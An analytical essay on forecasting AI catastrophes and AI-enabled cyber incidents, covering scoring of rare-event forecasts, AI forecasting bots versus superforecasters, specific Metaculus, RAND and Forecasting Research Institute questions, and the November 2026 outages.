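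Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having seen one, because thousands of small impacts show how the frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable way to extrapolate to an AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In a tournament held in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less and another quarter at 12% or more. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

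They argue that a good track record on other questions doesn't help much, because exaggerating the probability of rare events barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except for never going below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better one would score higher, an organiser would need about 100 million forecasts from each under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score. These figures assume that the two answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, luck would affect them almost equally and roughly 100,000 would be enough, which is still far too many for any real tournament.

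Short records can also favor forecasters who underestimate a risk. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. Until one happens, people who say 0% score better than those who correctly say 2%, and there is an even chance that none happens for 34 years or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a reason they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch does not qualify. They add that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters, which may inflate the average estimate of the risk.

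Their case is strong for extinction but weaker for smaller incidents. They accept that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". Insurers' estimates for car accidents might vary by 20% depending on the class they choose, while estimates for political events vary more and estimates for extinction vary most. An AI-enabled fraud or cyberattack is much closer to a political event than to extinction. It resembles older frauds and attacks, and questions about its first two months are settled within two months, so a forecaster can build a track record.

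The other main reply is that decisions need some probability, even an unstated one. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss. Anyone who rejects it because of its cost is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 1%. A range can be enough to decide. If the chance is between 0.01% and 17%, a range as wide as Freitas-Groff's, a precaution against that loss is worthwhile at any cost below $100,000 and not worthwhile at any cost above $170 million. That is too wide to show whether the $10 million precaution is worthwhile, and quoting the range's midpoint would hide this.

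Narayanan and Kapoor give similar advice. They want policies that fit many possible levels of risk and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied under their essay that the policies should also hold up if the risk is high, and that people who call all the estimates unreliable can't be confident that restricting AI would make things worse. The reader is right about that. The doubt applies to low estimates as much as to high ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the risk might be underestimated because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions.

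### Forecasts by AI systems

A government could hire superforecasters to work through all these methods, but Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that this costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, which is a serious drawback in the first weeks of a crisis. AI systems are much faster and cheaper, and in 2026 they became about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

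In the summer 2026 round of Metaculus' comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). This is effectively a tie, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so adding weak forecasters to a pool can make its forecasts worse.

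By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from the company Cassi AI, scored slightly better than the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. These questions often concern one-off events, so they come closest to testing forecasting without a base rate. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

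Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems rely on market prices and so can't resist when a market overreacts to news. The company has a commercial interest, but the objection matters for new kinds of crisis, when there may be no market to consult or the market may be wrong, as share prices were in February 2020. By contrast, the superforecaster Robert de Neufville, who has worked with an AI forecasting company, now rates the AI systems more highly. In August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest, and de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they were now close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had thought they couldn't compete.

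Accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to unusual ones. Alexander reports that about a year earlier AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen to one thing if another occurred. Officials in a crisis mostly need such answers, since they want to know what will happen with and without some measure. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing conditional forecasting with a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what would have happened, which nobody could do for Texas in May 2020.

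Forecasters have also done poorly on AI progress. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. Alexander gives this as an example of how they have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. This is only one example, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. A good general forecasting record was therefore a poor guide to who would be right about a technology that was changing quickly.

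None of these tests isolates the first weeks of a new kind of event. The Metaculus and ForecastBench averages mix such questions with many routine ones, so a bot could match the professionals overall while failing on the few that had no precedent. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which AI models continually estimate the chance of catastrophes (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Its forecasts will be hard to check because the events are so rare, a problem Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

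To find out how well AI systems forecast unprecedented crises, researchers would have to test them on new events as they happen. Asking today's systems to forecast COVID-19 as of January 2020 wouldn't work, because they learned the outcome in training. Metaculus could label questions that open within eight weeks of an event with no close precedent, and report bots' and professional forecasters' scores on those questions separately.

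## Recorded forecasts of AI incidents

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Metaculus users began forecasting whether an AI cyberattack would cause a billion-dollar disaster by the end of 2024 (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely*). The 84 people who answered put the chance at about 1%, and the disaster did not happen.

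The think tank RAND later ran its own forecasting platform. On 19 December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened the question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which covered attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power, hospitals or banks, before 1 July 2026. The 67 forecasters' final forecast was 4%, and no such attack had been confirmed by the deadline.

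### What two correct "no" answers are worth

These forecasts have nearly perfect Brier scores, 0.0001 and 0.0016, but we learn very little from them. Suppose one person gave RAND's event a 4% chance and another gave it 20%. If the event doesn't happen, that favours the first person by a factor of only 0.96/0.80, or 1.2. It would take about 13 independent questions like this, all ending in "no", to favour the first person tenfold.

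The 4% is also the crowd's last forecast before the question closed, when there was almost no time left for an attack. Someone who followed the news closely should have been well below 4% by then. The forecast may have stayed that high because some people answered months earlier and never updated, as in the mpox forecasts. The 4% doesn't show what the crowd believed in December, when there were six months to go.

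RAND's resolution criteria set a low bar for AI involvement. A credible report that called an attack "AI-assisted" was enough, even if the hackers had only used AI to write phishing emails. The other criteria were stricter. A government or a major security company had to attribute the attack to a state, and the attack had to disrupt operations, for example by causing a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million. It also had to happen in one of 19 named countries, which did not include Ukraine or Poland. All of this had to be true by the deadline. Governments sometimes take months to disclose an attack, so the "no" means only that nobody had publicly reported and attributed a qualifying attack by 1 July.

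### The espionage campaign and the hacking benchmark

In November 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out an espionage campaign. According to the background text of the RAND Forecasting Initiative question, AI did about 80–90% of the work (Anthropic's own figure), including finding weaknesses, breaking in and stealing data, with little human involvement. Researchers considered it the first publicly known case of its kind.

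The closest thing to a forecast of the spying campaign is the Metaculus question *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025), which opened in January 2025 and was contributed by a forecasting community named after the AI critic Gary Marcus. Its three forecasters gave such an attack a 19% chance by the end of the year. Their Brier score is 0.66 if a spying campaign counts as a "large-scale cyberattack" and 0.04 if it doesn't. Three forecasters are too few for either score to tell us much.

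The campaign would not have counted as a "yes" on either of the larger questions, because RAND's criteria excluded pure espionage and Metaculus's required a disaster costing $1 billion. The people who wrote the questions were thinking about blackouts, so the crowds' low odds were compatible with a serious new kind of AI misuse. A question about whether an AI company would catch state hackers using its model for most of an attack would have been just as easy to settle and much more informative.

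Errors in forecasts of what AI could do were easier to measure. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about AI progress in 2025, and the research group Epoch AI reviewed the results.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
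| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Among the benchmarks, forecasters missed by the most on Cybench, which is the most relevant to AI-enabled attacks. The median forecaster expected a little over half of the actual rise. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely reasons. Some forecasters noted that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would bring scrutiny. This second group was forecasting what companies would report as well as what their models could do, much as epidemiologists in March 2020 had to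 forecast testing as well as infections.

Half of the forecasters expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, yet the group gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' biological and chemical risk from "medium" to "high", which it did (a Brier score of 0.49). Many doubted that models could give much help to people without training. The group did better on OpenAI's ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own, giving 60% and 65% to increases that happened. However, it overestimated both scores on the software benchmark and public concern about AI.

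Forecasters underestimated how good AI would become at hacking in 2025, but the disasters they had given low odds did not occur. As with Log4Shell, the capability to cause damage differed from the damage done. A forecaster who learns that models have improved more than expected should raise the odds of an incident, but by less than the benchmark gain might suggest.

### The 2026 expert panel

The fullest set of forecasts about AI harm comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected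 the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks.

Both expert groups gave a 50% chance that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. A constant risk of about 4% a year would give almost the same result, since it adds up to 62% by the end of 2050 and reaches half of that in late 2035. A constant risk is as hard to believe here as it was with Laplace's rule. The forecasters may expect safety measures to keep pace with AI, or they may not have checked whether their answers were consistent.

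It will take a long time to find out who was right. The chance of five years without a major event is about 82% at the experts' rate of 4% a year and about 92% at the rate implied by the public's answer, so that outcome would be only weak evidence for the public's forecast over the experts'.

The panel's cybercrime forecasts can be checked much sooner. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The table compares the median expert's forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress with a continuation of that growth.

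| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Growth of 27% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

Even the forecast for rapid progress falls below the recent trend by 2031. That may be sensible, because growth usually slows, and forecasts that extended the mpox curve in August 2022 were about three times too high. But it may repeat the mistake people made with Cybench. The experts did allow for higher losses, giving a one in four chance that they reach $93 billion or more if progress is rapid. The FBI's total for 2026 will be the first test, though it will include only the losses that victims report.

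The Forecasting Research Institute also asks AI systems about far larger disasters. On 10 September 2026, four leading models gave a median 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, with individual answers from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts had said 2% that spring.

### When the wording decides

The same panel estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median answer was 2030, with a 25% chance by 2028. The survey closed on 10 June. On 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

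The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released both models, so the panel's forecast is still open under the written rules. A foreign company that relied on those models would have cared only about when a major government would first cut off access to a leading model. The answer to that question would have been "in two days", and the panel's median would have been years too late.

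Some forecasters who expected a late restriction had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether its maker may publish it. The directive fits their argument well, but anyone who read their late dates as a forecast that governments would leave AI companies alone would have been badly misled.

Differences in wording also make forecasts hard to compare. Metaculus lists several questions related to the one by dschwarz and will_aldred. On one of these, users in late 2025 gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or cost at least $1 billion before 2032. The expert panel's 62% by 2050 looks much more optimistic, but its threshold for damage was a hundred times higher. The two groups still disagree on more closely matched questions. Metaculus users gave a 40% chance that a malfunction would kill at least 1,000 people or cost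 $200 billion before 2032. The panel gave at most a 25% chance by 2031 to an event with lower thresholds for both deaths and cost, even though lower thresholds should make the probability higher.

Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus cover few questions and that their resolution criteria can be gamed. For unprecedented events, a partial solution is to ask one narrow question that is easy to settle and one broad enough to include variants nobody has thought of. The gap between the two forecasts would have been informative in June 2026. The broad question will be harder to settle, since someone has to judge, for example, whether people "widely attributed" a disaster to AI.

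### Extrapolating recorded incidents

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. It recorded 233 such events in 2024. One extrapolation, made for a forecasting hackathon, projects 6 to 11 times as many a year by 2030, which over five years means growth of 43% to 62% a year.

The model assumes that the expected number of incidents is multiplied by a constant each year, allows for faster growth from about 2021, and gives recent years extra weight. When its makers tested it on 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data, it did not always beat a baseline that extended the recent average, but it did much better in 2024, when the count jumped. They consider this a good tradeoff because accuracy matters most when growth speeds up. But a model that always predicts acceleration will look best in a year of acceleration, as the "extremist" forecaster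 did in Lerch and colleagues' simulation. The 2024 result can't show whether the model would have predicted a surge that never came.

A bigger problem with the data is that the database includes only incidents that became public, and its definitions change. One person compiled about half of the reports. If AI caused 2,000 incidents every year, and the database captured 10% of them now and 30% in 2030, its count would triple even though the number of incidents had stayed the same. The database could also understate growth, because a chatbot's harmful advice is news the first time but may not be the thousandth.

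The projection is therefore a forecast of the number of records, which might help an agency decide how many people to hire to read them. It is of little use for predicting a new kind of incident, because the model can only forecast more of the kinds already in the database.

### The autumn of 2026

The autumn of 2026 tested early judgement again, and most of the results are not yet in. In late November, after a cyberattack on FIFA, football's world governing body, and a breach of the US Air Force's main cloud platform, Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, asked whether the threat from hackers had grown that year, and collected several measures for Newsweek:

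- CISA, the US cyber agency, added 246 software flaws to its list of those that attackers have exploited by 30 September, compared with 245 in all of 2025.
- A privacy nonprofit counted 1,969 data breaches in the first half of 2026, about 10% fewer than a year earlier.
- The security company CrowdStrike recorded an 89% rise in activity by attackers who use AI.

None of these measures covers October or November. Specialists told Stevenson that ransomware and attacks on software flaws had increased, but that better detection, new disclosure rules and incomplete records made it impossible to calculate an overall rise. Analysts of the war in Ukraine had the same difficulty in 2022.

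Then, in mid-November, several large systems failed within a week, starting with Microsoft's, which was down for a day. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists the later failures and the causes that companies and officials gave.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November | All US flights, for hours | Work to replace copper wire with fibre flooded an old system with data |
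| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase, with delays at other banks | A software bug |
| 16 November | Some United Airlines departures | A "technology issue", not a security problem |
| 17 November | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud, for a few thousand users | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott's website and app sign-in | A technical issue |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance |

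Many people suspected an attack. *Six Days in November* (Grech, 2026) describes viral videos that tied the outages to Iranian sabotage of supermarket freezers in Europe, and broadcasters who told audiences that leaders were lying. None offered evidence. Grech, a commentator, doesn't accept the official explanations either, but acknowledges that every organisation that named a cause blamed its own systems. On 22 November, *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reported that officials still had no evidence that the failures were connected or malicious.

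A week without evidence of an attack makes an attack less likely, by an amount that depends on how quickly investigators usually find one. Suppose someone put the chance of an attack at 10% on 13 November and thought investigators would find signs of a real one within a week half the time. After a week without such signs, the chance falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%. It should probably fall further in this case, because hackers who disrupt a service are easier to notice than spies, and an attacker would have had to make several unrelated organisations each mistake the attack for a fault of their own.

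The apparent pattern was also partly due to increased news attention. A hotel chain's sign-in problem would hardly have made national news in October. Real attacks, including a separate theft of JPMorgan customer data, also made the larger story easier to believe.

When the internet company Cloudflare failed on 18 November 2025, taking X and ChatGPT offline for many users, traders on a prediction market bet on whether investigators would discover within three days that a state had hacked it. *The Nov. 18 Cloudflare Outage* (Hicks), by an analyst at a network-monitoring company, traces the failure to a configuration change. The three-day deadline made "yes" unlikely even if a state had been responsible, because attributing an attack usually takes much longer.

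AI may have contributed indirectly to the November 2026 outages. Three days after the last failure, International Business Times' *Cyber Experts Mostly Blame Interconnected Systems and AI 'Patching' For Outages* (2026) reported specialists' view that AI finds software flaws so quickly that organisations are rushing to fix them, and that hurried fixes break things. This is the specialists' inference, as none of the organisations in the table blamed AI. Whether an outage caused by a hurried fix counts as an "AI incident" depends on the definition. RAND's criteria excluded disruptions caused solely by defensive measures, while the expert panel's phrase "AI-driven event" could be read to include or exclude such an outage.

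### Dated forecasts that are still open

Most of that autumn's public forecasts had no probabilities. The clearest numbers are older and come from Sentinel, a forecasting group that Nuño Sempere runs.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Forecast | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Sentinel | 14% chance of a cyberattack or campaign costing over $15 billion within a year | Yes, in April 2027 |
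| 9 October | AI companies, as reported by Axios | A major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, within 6 to 12 months | Partly, by October 2027 |
| 22 November | More than 50 leaders in government, AI and business | Attacks will be "constant" and "highly disruptive" for 18 months | No |

*US seizes Iranian cargo ship, Iran-US peace talks uncertain, cyberattack estimates* (Sempere, 2026) reported the April forecast soon after Anthropic had called its Mythos model too dangerous to release. The group's forecast was 14%, and individual Sentinel forecasters ranged from 5% to 25%. They mentioned three email worms of the early 2000s as past cases that had reached $15 billion. With three events in about 26 years, Laplace's rule gives (3 + 1)/(26 + 2), or 14%. Starting the count after the last of the worms, in 2004, gives 22 years without such an event and a chance of about 4%. The group may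 not have used either calculation, but its forecast is close to what someone would get by assuming that the era of email worms is a fair guide to the era of AI agents.

Sentinel's forecasters also put a 5% chance on damage of at least $78 billion. If the chance of damage falls off steadily between those two figures and beyond, the tail parameter is about 1.6, almost the same as Cirillo and Taleb found for epidemics. Two rounded numbers aren't enough to establish the tail parameter, but they do show that the forecasters expected most of the risk to come from rare, enormous losses.

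*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) reports the October forecast and criticizes it. Axios had reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of an attack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Lawson replies that cyber policy has followed the same script for thirty years, in which catastrophe is always close and only fear will move politicians to act. The record supports Lawson, since thirty years without such an attack gives about a 3% chance of one in the next year under Laplace's rule. That estimate is probably too low, because many of those years came before software could carry out most of an espionage campaign by itself. The companies also know more than outsiders about what their unreleased models can do, but they have more reason to want attention.

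*Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports the November forecast. According to the extract in Political Wire's *Brace for More Outages* (2026), the leaders were unanimous and compared the cyberattacks of 2027 to weather that people will have to live with. Unanimity among 50 people who read the same news and talk to one another is much weaker evidence than it sounds. No outcome could clearly prove the forecast wrong, because nobody defined "highly disruptive". A checkable version might be "Will a cyberattack cut off power, water or card payments for at least a million people for a day before 22 May 2028?"

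### What carries over from other crises

AI incidents are a little like infections because successful attacks can be copied, but they have grown much more slowly so far. At CrowdStrike's rate of 89% a year, AI-assisted activity would rise by only about 10% in eight weeks, whereas COVID-19 cases doubled every few days in March 2020. Underestimating exponential growth is therefore a smaller problem in the first weeks of an AI incident than in a pandemic, unless the software spreads by itself, as NotPetya did. It matters more for forecasts a year ahead, such as those of AI companies' revenue, which grew nearly fivefold in 2025.

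In February 2020, the slowdown in China hid the growth elsewhere. A more useful lesson from this is to track old and new trends separately, because general statistics could hide growth in AI-assisted attacks in the same way. If 50 of 1,000 attacks a year used AI, and those rose by 89% while the rest fell by 15%, the total would fall by 10%, about as much as the privacy nonprofit's count of breaches did in 2026.

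Many organisations rely on the same few cloud companies and AI models, much as banks relied on the same mortgage market before 2008. One configuration change at Cloudflare took down services that had nothing else in common, and a bug at one bank delayed payments at several. Suppose ten hospitals each have a system with a 1% chance of failing in a given week. If the systems are separate, the chance of all ten failing together is negligible. If all ten hospitals use the same system, it is 1%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so the hospitals' past records would look much the same until the week when all ten failed. New York Fed staff had a similar problem when they judged the risk of a banking collapse from decades without one. Barro dealt with this by looking for crashes elsewhere, and for AI the nearest equivalent may be the history of outages at shared technology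 suppliers.

Cyber campaigns are the closest match because AI incidents also often involve adversaries, and victims who may not know or say what happened. Early numbers can be far off. In April 2026 hackers broke into Canvas, an education platform, and claimed to have data on 275 million people. Public filings confirmed about 18,400, according to Stevenson, which is about 15,000 times fewer. The true figure may be anywhere between them. A forecasting question that settles on the first published number would mostly test how well forecasters guessed the hackers' claim. It would be better to set a period in which the attack has to happen, then wait about six more months before settling the question, so that victims and investigators have time to report.

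In an AI incident, unlike in any of the earlier crises, the company that runs the model can change it or switch it off within hours, and a government can cut off access almost as fast, as the directive of June 2026 showed. So the course of an incident may depend on a decision by a few people, which is hard to forecast from past data, as Metaculus users found when they tried to predict WHO's declaration on mpox. Asking for two forecasts would help, one assuming that the company withdraws the model and one assuming that it doesn't. If the attackers are running a downloaded copy of an open model, only the second applies, because nobody can recall the copy.
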